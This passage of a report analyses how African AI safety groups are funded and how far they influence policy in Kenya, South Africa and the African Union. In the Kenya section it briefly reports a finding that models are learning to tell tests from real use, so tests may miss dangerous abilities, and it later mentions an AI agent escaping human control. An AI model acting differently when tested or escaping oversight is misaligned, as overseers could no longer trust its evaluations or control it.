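The Cape Town fellowship cost around $20,500 per fellow, or $205,000 for all ten. The three contributions in the table cover at most about $132,500 of this, assuming the Cooperative AI Foundation paid its whole pledge. The pledge depended on the organisers raising another $35,000, a condition they expected the Foundation to waive. The Foundation later confirmed that it had funded the programme but did not say how much it had paid. It also named the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a funder, which may account for some of the remaining $72,500, and credited the company Lambda with providing computing power.

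The public contributed very little. Hyams's account on Manifund records donations of $2,500, $20 and $10, which together would cover about an eighth of the cost of one fellow.

The largest omission from the table is probably the hub, which IDRC funds jointly with the British government through AI4D. Britain announced the hub together with a £2.75 million project. According to iAfrica, that money is not for the hub but for the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which will run trials of AI tools in Africa and Asia. The hub's budget has to cover three years of work, so it could well exceed any single grant in the table.

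The table also excludes any bounties that the British institute paid Hyams's team. The true total for African AI safety work is therefore more than $1 million, perhaps much more.

### What the smaller appeals asked for

AI Safety East Africa asked for between $500 and $5,000 on Manifund. The minimum would have paid for administration and communication tools. The maximum would also have covered small research grants, local workshops and help for learners with unfinished projects. The maximum was less than a quarter of the cost of one fellow in Cape Town, but the group reported no external funding.

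Checking who will receive a grant and how they will use it may take a grant-maker nearly as long for $5,000 as for $100,000. Large funders therefore have a reason to prefer organisations that can already spend large sums. A small fund run by people who know the East African groups could probably do more with $50,000 than a large funder could by adding two or three fellows to an existing programme.

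ILINA's more ambitious appeal on Manifund sought $12,000 for each junior research fellow, plus conference travel, and at one point was still $79,950 short of its goal. By then Abungu had asked how to transfer the funds to ILINA, so the appeal had probably raised some money, but it doesn't show how much.

### How many fellows a grant pays for

ILINA wanted the money for "more competitive stipends", which implies it had been paying less than $12,000. The table shows how many fellows each sum would support if the earlier stipend was $3,500 and ILINA spent the whole sum on stipends.

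| Sum | Fellows at $3,500 | Fellows at $12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 from Open Philanthropy | 84 | 24 |
| $369,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 105 | 30 |
| $79,950 still to raise on Manifund | 22 | 6 |

The real numbers would be lower because a fellowship also needs staff, and ILINA has other work to pay for. In Cape Town, stipends made up only 46% of the budget. At that share, a fellow on a $12,000 stipend would cost ILINA about $26,000, and the $369,000 would pay for 14 fellows. ILINA's fellowship is remote, so it doesn't have to house anyone, and the right figure is probably between 14 and 30.

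The higher stipend would come to $3,000 a month over the four months of project work in 2026. The University of Cape Town advertised the same amount for the Cape Town fellowship, which also covered flights and accommodation. A law graduate in Nairobi who has to support a family may turn down a fellowship that pays $3,500 for several months of research. ILINA also couldn't supervise 84 fellows properly, because it would have trouble finding enough mentors, so a higher stipend wouldn't in practice mean 60 fewer fellows.

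But the extra $8,500 per fellow comes to $85,000 for ten fellows, which could probably employ at least one researcher in Nairobi for a year. There are so few jobs for people who finish these programmes that ILINA might build more expertise by paying ten fellows somewhat less and hiring one of them afterwards. The best stipend is the lowest one that still attracts the people ILINA most wants, and ILINA could estimate it by asking people who decline a place why they did.

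### One fellowship in Cambridge

Open Philanthropy gave £809,000, then worth about $1.0 million, to the Existential Risks Alliance for a summer research fellowship in Cambridge, England. The grant is about as large as all the contributions in the first table combined.

The notice is undated, but the grant was probably made in January 2023, because the funder mentions support from that month in a later award of about $768,000 (Longterm Wiki, *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship*). According to Longterm Wiki's *ERA*, a third grant of about $2.3 million followed in 2025 for two fellowship programmes and a conference. Open Philanthropy gave the Cambridge organisation about $4.1 million in total, ten times the $411,000 it is known to have given to Abungu and AI Safety South Africa.

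Some of the difference is easy to justify, because Cambridge is expensive and has many more senior researchers who can supervise a beginner. The Cape Town organisers, however, promote their city as a cheaper alternative to Britain and the United States. Open Philanthropy doesn't say in its notices how many fellows the Cambridge grants supported, so the cost per fellow can't be compared. Even a cheaper fellowship would be poor value if its fellows learned much less, and neither programme has published follow-up that would show whether they did.

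### Why the money goes through American charities

ILINA and AI Safety South Africa each use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages grants for a project without its own legal status. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in California sponsors ILINA, and Ashgro sponsors AI Safety South Africa.

Suppose an American foundation wants to give $100,000 to a group of five people in Cape Town. If the group isn't a registered charity, it may not have a bank account in its own name. If it is registered only in South Africa, the foundation has to do extra legal checks before giving it money. The foundation can instead give the money to an American charity that has agreed to sponsor the group. The sponsor takes a fee, pays the group's bills and stipends, keeps the accounts, and is legally responsible for making sure the money serves a charitable purpose.

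Fiscal sponsorship lets a new group start work without first setting up a charity and hiring an accountant. The practice is also common outside Africa. Ashgro is the receiving charity for eight entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, one of them shared with another charity. The Cape Town hub doesn't need a sponsor because a university can hold grants itself.

The Cape Town fellowship set aside 8% of its budget for fiscal sponsorship. For ten fellows, that is $16,400, a little less than an eleventh fellow would cost. The price is reasonable for accounts and legal cover, but the sponsor, rather than the group, gains experience managing grants. A group that relies on a sponsor for ten years may still be unable to receive a grant from its own government. It would also be in trouble if the sponsor closed or decided that the project was too much work. Local registration is probably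 worth the effort for a group with several paid staff and steady funding.

### Do the funders set the agenda?

Funders can influence research without giving orders, because applicants know what funders like to support. The worry for African groups is that they will end up studying what matters to donors in California, London or Ottawa.

The Cape Town fellowship is the clearest case of a foreign foundation choosing a programme's main topics. Its organisers told donors that fellows would work on topics in line with the Cooperative AI Foundation's objectives, and one of their aims was to steer talented people into areas the Foundation had chosen. They also hoped to "shape the African AI safety research agenda", and so influence what other Africans would study. None of the three projects presented at the closing showcase was specifically about Africa.

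The university's advertisement invited applicants to propose their own projects, and the appeal offered a "wildcard track" for other subjects. But the appeal presented that track as something for funders to support, so a fellow with an unusual idea might still have needed a donor willing to fund it.

Other grants were also for specific subjects. Open Philanthropy's first grant to Abungu was for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism, and the British institute's grant was for evaluation science, which the institute needs for its own work.

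Development funders also have priorities, and the hub's plans to study disinformation and gender-based violence fit what British and Canadian aid agencies usually support. Shock said in the University of Cape Town's *UCT launches African Hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025) that the hub's aim was to get Africa's priorities into global debates, and IDRC describes the hub in almost the same words. Both may well mean it, but a funder and its grantee would want to say this whether or not it was true. An IDRC employee also helped write the white paper, so it is hard to separate the hub's agenda from its funder's.

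The usual reply is that the groups choose their own questions and then look for funding. The best evidence for this is general support, which recipients can spend on any part of their work and which makes up $486,000, or nearly half, of the first table's total. After winning Tallinn's support, ILINA also moved its governance projects towards African policymaking in 2026 and dropped the word "existential" from its description of them. Evidently no funder required it to stay focused on extinction risk.

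The founders of AI Safety East Africa paid for its work themselves, and they still chose to teach technical AI safety and AI governance, much the same subjects as the funded groups. They may have hoped for grants later, and most of the available teaching material comes from abroad, but it is hard to argue that donor money created their interest.

ILINA's appeal to donors complicates the reply. Unlike the 2026 research areas, it uses "AI x risk", short for existential risk, four times in a few sentences. ILINA may be using the words each audience knows. Or its staff may believe that donors wouldn't pay for the African policy work if ILINA described it in its own terms. In that case, the funders have some influence over how ILINA presents itself, if not over what it studies.

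Funders probably have more influence over which groups survive than over what any one group thinks. A graduate can apply to ILINA to study biological misuse or try the hub to study election disinformation, but someone who wants to teach AI safety in French in Dakar has no obvious funder. Over several years, such gaps could shape the field more than any condition in a grant agreement.

British groups depend on foreign money too, as the Cambridge fellowship did on Open Philanthropy. But British researchers whose work doesn't interest American foundations can apply to their own government, which funds AI safety work, an option most African researchers don't have.

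### African money

No African government or philanthropist is known to have made a grant to ILINA, AI Safety South Africa or any of the volunteer groups. The head of Nigeria's information technology agency spoke at AI Safety Nigeria's summit, but there is no record of the agency paying for it.

Some public money reaches the field indirectly. The University of Cape Town, a public institution, provided facilities and research positions for the fellowship through its AI Initiative. Kenya presumably pays something towards its work in the international network of safety institutes, but it hasn't published a budget. Eswatini's standards authority is the clearest case of an African public body backing an AI safety institution. It is a partner in the new centre in Mbabane, though the amount it is contributing is also unknown.

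Local public funding wouldn't automatically give researchers more freedom. A government that uses AI to watch journalists is unlikely to pay for a study of that surveillance, but a foreign foundation might. A mixture of funders would be safer, since a group could then lose one without closing or changing its subject.

The only Africans known to have paid for this work with their own money are volunteers such as the founders of AI Safety East Africa.

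## How far these groups influence African policy

No African government is known to have changed a decision on frontier AI because one of these groups asked it to. Several groups have met officials, and one idea they favour, a state-backed AI safety institute, appeared in a draft South African policy that the government later withdrew. Organisations that work on everyday harms from AI have got further, with seats on official bodies in Kenya and South Africa.

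### Access, ideas and decisions

Evidence of influence comes at three levels:

1. **Access:** a group meets officials, trains them or sits on a committee with them.
2. **Ideas in policy texts:** a strategy, draft or law contains something the group had proposed.
3. **Traceable decisions:** a government does something it would not otherwise have done, and documents or officials connect the decision to the group.

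Access to policymakers is the easiest thing to prove, but it is weak evidence of results. AI Safety South Africa had an hour with Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, at the February 2026 roundtable, and his priorities did not change.

Ideas in a policy can mislead about who influenced it, because several people often propose the same thing. The foreword to South Africa's draft promised "intergenerational equity", so that AI would serve future generations as well as the present one. This is much more likely to have come from environmental law than from the longtermism a reader might associate with ILINA. Environmental lawyers have used the phrase for decades, and South Africa's constitution protects the environment for "present and future generations". A distinctive idea would be better evidence. If Kenya's policy defined severe harm as a loss of 5% of GDP, for example, Ireri and colleagues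 would be the obvious source, since AI companies set their thresholds in dollars.

The best evidence for tracing a policy decision to a group's input would be a ministry's published reply to the comments it received, showing which ones it accepted. Without that, outsiders have to rely on what groups and officials say about each other. Eswatini's standards authority clearly founded its new centre with an outside partner, AICE Africa, but AICE Africa isn't a frontier safety group.

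### What governments say about safety

The July 2026 study by Iluobe and Selvan provides the most systematic evidence on policy texts. It covers the strategies, as well as 35 speeches and other statements from 2023 to 2026. It measures what governments say about AI, but not who persuaded them to say it.

They distinguish two kinds of safety. "Proximate" safety concerns harms from systems already in use, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. "Structural" safety concerns longer-term dangers, including the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the loss of human oversight, and AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. Structural safety therefore includes catastrophic risk from frontier models, but is broader.

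The two researchers read every document in full because they judged the collection too small and varied to analyse with software. They graded each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and how specific it was about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. They sorted the speeches and statements into three types. "Development Champions" focus mainly on growth, "Governance Advocates" give more weight to ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" combine strong ambitions for development with serious discussion of risk.

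| | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements | Type of speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance Advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
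| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development Champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Uganda | Not graded | Low | Development Champion |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not graded | Not graded |

Development got a high grade everywhere except in the Moroccan government's speeches and statements. Only the Moroccan and South African strategies had a cautious tone. A written strategy is a poor guide to a government's priorities. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, got a fairly high grade for safety, but the country's leaders hardly mention safety when they speak.

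A government can get a high safety grade without worrying about frontier AI. Nigeria's strategy has a formal system for assessing and classifying risks. Kenya's covers job losses, the power of technology platforms and "data colonialism", the worry that foreign companies take data from poorer countries and keep most of the benefit. These are near-term concerns, like most of those in the collection. Iluobe and Selvan's tables have only one safety grade for each country, so readers can't check which governments came closest to discussing frontier risk.

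The grades also show little sign that a local safety group makes a difference. Morocco has the highest grades despite having no known group, and Zambia's are low even though it has one. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa do better, but they are among Africa's largest economies, which might explain their grades just as well. With so few countries, this evidence is only suggestive.

The study has other limits. It used thirty-five documents from eleven sources, about three each, so a single speech could change a country's grade. The researchers included only occasions on which AI was a central subject, and left out some documents because of language and translation problems. They don't report whether they each graded the documents separately and compared results. They refer to twelve national strategies in the introduction and thirteen in the methods section. The table of grades has thirteen, so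 "twelve" is probably left over from an earlier draft. More importantly, they don't specify which South African document they graded, although by mid-2026 the government had published a framework and then a draft policy, which it withdrew.

Iluobe and Selvan are also close to the community whose concerns they write about. They thank Chinasa Okolo, Jonathan Shock and people they met at an effective altruism conference in London, and they argue that governments should pay more attention to structural risks. Their grades may still be right, but a second set from researchers with no view on the matter would be a useful check. The study probably understates the problem in one respect, because most African states have no AI strategy and the sample therefore consists of the governments that have thought hardest about AI.

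### Kenya

Kenya ought to be the easiest place for a frontier safety group to influence policy. ILINA is in Nairobi, the country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and the government has been writing an AI policy to follow its 2025 strategy.

Strathmore University's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) claims the most influence on the strategy, describing its part in developing it as "significant". The claim is plausible, because the centre has worked on African AI policy for about five years and publishes regular reports on AI across the continent. But the centre gives no example of a passage that its staff wrote or changed.

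CIPIT's access to officials is better documented. Two cohorts have completed its four-month fellowship on AI governance for policymakers and regulators, and these officials have an obvious contact at CIPIT when a minister needs advice on a subject such as liability. ILINA, by contrast, trains students and recent graduates, who may take ten years to reach a post with any power over policy. But few of the people CIPIT trains are likely to learn much about frontier risk from its own research. Its many publications include work on potato disease, data workers' employment rights and a cabinet committee on AI, but none has a title that refers to frontier models or catastrophic risk.

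By September 2026 the new policy was at the draft validation stage, according to Emmanuel Kata of the government's ICT Security Directorate. The principal secretary and the cabinet secretary had to approve the draft before the public could comment. Kata was speaking at a Daystar University meeting on the International AI Safety Report 2026. Carina Prunkl, the report's lead writer, took part, and the British High Commissioner spoke about Britain's partnership with Kenya on AI safety. The Standard covered the meeting.

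Kenyan officials heard about frontier risk while their policy was still in draft. One finding presented was that models are becoming able to tell a test from real use, so a test might miss a dangerous ability. This matters to a government deciding how much to trust a foreign company's safety results. Kata said threats were growing as fast as AI itself and called for governance and monitoring, but the remark was too general to show whether the finding will affect the policy.

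The newspaper's account doesn't mention ILINA or any other Kenyan safety group. The evidence came from an international report, which a British diplomat and a private university helped to present. Daystar's vice-chancellor, Laban Ayiro, used the occasion to ask the government to include private universities in AI research. He also wanted people who understand AI at the public consultation, arguing that a hall full of people who don't would give only "obvious answers". His advice would favour groups like ILINA, but it could exclude the market traders and loan applicants whose experience Orembo wants governments to hear.

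Orembo has the strongest formal position in this debate because she sits on the technical committee developing the policy. In her Tech Policy Press article, she praised the Communications Authority for setting up a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator supervises new AI products while companies try them out. If the final policy gives people a right to appeal against automated decisions, or requires tests in Kenyan languages, her seat on the committee will be part of the reason. It would be hard to say how large a part, since many other people want the same things and committees rarely publish who proposed what.

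ILINA doesn't appear to have had comparable access. It seems to have helped organise the February roundtable at which Thigo spoke. Abungu has also written a paper with Stephanie Kasaon, who contributed to Kenya's work for the international network. He has taught at Strathmore, so he may well know people at CIPIT. These connections are useful, but less so than sitting on a committee or teaching regulators. ILINA may have met officials privately, and small groups sometimes have good reason not to publicise such meetings. The public consultation will give it a more open way to influence policy, and its fellows were already writing about African AI policymaking in 2026.

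### South Africa

At the end of November 2026, South Africa still had no national AI policy. Its cabinet had approved a draft in March, and the government published it on 10 April with two months for comment. The draft would have created seven new bodies, which Cohen (2026), in *An ubuntu ghost in the machine?*, listed with some exasperation. They included a National AI Safety Institute, a regulator to audit AI systems and an ombudsperson to hear complaints about automated decisions.

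The news site News24 then discovered that some of the academic journals in the reference list did not exist. At least six of the 67 references were false, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Appoints Independent Panel to Rebuild Draft AI Policy*. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft, saying the failure had damaged its credibility (SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026)). Someone had used generative AI to help compile the references, and the department's checks had missed the mistakes. It was a good example of deployment risk, since the inadequate checks contributed as much to the failure as the model's errors.

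In May, Malatsi appointed a panel of seven experts to review the policy, chaired by Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand. ITWeb's *Malatsi appoints AI advisory panel* lists Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, Orembo's organisation, among the members. Research ICT Africa therefore has someone on the official body in both countries. None of the affiliations ITWeb lists is a frontier safety group, and nobody on the list comes from the hub at the University of Cape Town.

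The timetable has since slipped. In late May the department planned to send a new draft to cabinet by November and publish it for comment in January 2027, as Zawya's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* reported. By the end of October, cabinet was due to receive the draft by March 2027, with public comment to follow, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026). On 24 November, TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported that the officials rewriting the policy had told members of parliament they had no mandate to brief them. Meanwhile, the parliamentary committee was considering a proposal for a separate AI Act.

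Safety groups have had few chances to comment. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) builds on a 2024 framework and the 32 submissions the department received about it. The explanatory note doesn't name who made them. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, commented on the framework and complained that the government had not made it readily accessible to the public. Scott Timcke, who co-wrote the African safety white paper, assessed the framework with two colleagues at Research ICT Africa, and they wanted clearer plans for putting it into practice (Timcke, Schroeder and Haller, in *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*).

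No submission on the 2026 draft from AI Safety South Africa or the Cape Town hub is known, but this is weak evidence that neither wrote one, because submissions don't always become public. The draft was also open for only 16 days before Malatsi withdrew it, and organisations often submit close to the deadline. ACT (2026), a technology industry association, dated its comments 10 June, which was the original closing date and more than six weeks after the withdrawal. It evidently thought the draft's contents would matter to the next version.

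Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* that Malatsi told members of parliament in May that people had not widely contested much of the draft's substance before the references came to light. The panel can recommend revising or removing parts of the draft, so the final policy may or may not include the proposed safety institute. Even the original timetable left the design and funding of new institutions until the 2026/27 financial year.

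The institute is the closest match between an idea these groups support and an African government's policy text. Segun and colleagues had recommended an African AI Safety Institute seven months before the cabinet approved the draft, and several of them work in South Africa. But they proposed a continental body, while the draft proposed a national one like those in Britain, Japan and several other countries. Civil servants comparing South Africa with those countries could easily have reached the idea without the white paper. Without the drafting papers or an official's account, the match does not establish that these groups influenced the draft.

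It is also unclear from the name what such an institute would test. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) summarises the risks identified in the draft as algorithmic bias, data governance, cybersecurity, job losses and misinformation. When Malatsi published the draft, he warned that AI could deepen inequality and expose South Africans to technology built for very different contexts, according to The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* (2026). In November, Rosman warned publicly that he expected AI to eliminate "ridiculous numbers of jobs" and said the policy could not yet fully deal with this (van Rooyen, 2026, *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair*). An institute built around these concerns might spend its first years testing hiring software and credit scores.

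The University of Cape Town says its hub will offer African governments rapid research, risk assessment tools and support for their delegations in international talks. It doesn't name any government that has taken up the offer.

### The African Union and the two councils

Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance was a lead drafter of the Continental AI Strategy, which is the clearest case of someone from this community shaping an official text. Drafting a text gives a person much more influence than commenting on one, but ministers and officials revise such documents, so it is hard to know which sentences are hers. In any case, Iluobe and Selvan consider structural risks a peripheral part of the strategy.

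It is unclear how far the Africa AI Council has progressed since the Kigali summit endorsed it in April 2025, or whether it considered the safety taskforce that the Brookings brief proposed. In July 2026 Orembo was still arguing that Africa needed a regional safety institute, and she mentioned neither the council nor a taskforce. If a taskforce had been testing models by then, she would probably have discussed it, even though she prefers to work through the African Union.

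The Africa Public Interest AI Council is a newer, separate body with a similar name. The Samawati Collective founded it with support from Open Society Foundations, an international grant-maker. The council's six members will commission research, hold public discussions and advise governments for an initial two years. Its founders want ordinary people to help shape AI rules. The Standard lists the council's interests as democratic participation, cultural expression and economic opportunity, but does not list frontier safety. The council has no official powers, so it will have to compete for officials' attention with groups already seeking it.

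### After the 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and the calls to slow AI development that followed in September, gave African governments a reason to talk about frontier risk. It is unclear whether any of them formally responded. The officials responsible for AI policy were mostly dealing with other things. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reported that Malatsi was promising in September to have a new draft by March. Kata's comment at Daystar about growing threats came closer to a response, but The Standard's account of the meeting doesn't mention the attack or a slowdown. Governments may have discussed both in private, particularly in their security agencies.

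Most of the governments that Iluobe and Selvan studied would probably be reluctant to support a slowdown, because they present AI as a route to growth. A slowdown conflicts with growth less than it seems to, because a pause in building more powerful models would leave existing ones available. A clinic that wants to translate patient leaflets, for example, doesn't need a frontier model that can attack computer networks. A safety group could explain this to a ministry in two pages, which is more realistic than persuading it to worry about extinction.

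### Why influence has been weak

The groups' youth and small size explain much of why their influence is limited. The Cape Town hub opened more than a year after South Africa published its framework, and AI Safety East Africa taught its first courses in the year that Kenya adopted its strategy. CIPIT and Research ICT Africa had more policy experience by then, and officials tend to consult people they already know. But an individual's reputation can matter more than the organisation's age. Adams's centre was only months old when the African Union adopted the strategy she had helped draft.

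Governments that focus on development can still write rules on bias and privacy. That focus is the usual explanation for their lack of interest in safety, but it doesn't fit all the evidence. Nigeria's strategy got high grades for both development and safety, and six of the thirteen national strategies got at least medium-high for safety.

The focus on development better explains why frontier risk in particular gets so little attention, and Iluobe and Selvan add a practical reason. Near-term harms have identifiable victims and fit existing laws. They also affect politicians directly, and a minister who has seen a deepfake of herself already understands the problem of disinformation. Kenya holds a general election in 2027, and The Standard reports that Anthropic has described an account allegedly used to produce political content aimed at the country. By contrast, there is no identifiable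 Kenyan victim of an AI agent escaping human control, and no obvious Kenyan law to amend to address that risk.

Distance from the developers is a less convincing explanation for the groups' weak influence. Iluobe and Selvan cite a figure that Africa produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine-learning and large language models, and an official could reasonably ask what a ministry in Nairobi can do about a laboratory in San Francisco. But South Africa's cabinet still approved a draft that included a national safety institute. Distance also doesn't explain why the groups have little influence over decisions that African governments control, such as what software a hospital buys or whether a payment system has a backup.

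These groups have limited influence partly because of how governments make policy. If South African officials have no mandate to brief members of parliament, a small organisation in Cape Town has little chance of learning what the new draft contains, let alone changing it. Groups with a member on the expert panel have an advantage that good research cannot replace.

Inexperience and an unfamiliar subject are the two best-supported explanations, but they are hard to separate because the groups with the least policy experience also tend to work on the subject least familiar to officials. The Cape Town hub offers a partial comparison, since it is new but studies familiar harms. It has not named a government it has influenced either, which points to inexperience, although one young centre is weak evidence. Kenya's public consultation should be more informative. If ILINA and Orembo both submit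 detailed proposals and the government accepts only those on appeals and local languages, the unfamiliar subject will look like the greater obstacle. If it also adopts a proposal on testing frontier models, inexperience may mostly explain ILINA's earlier lack of influence.
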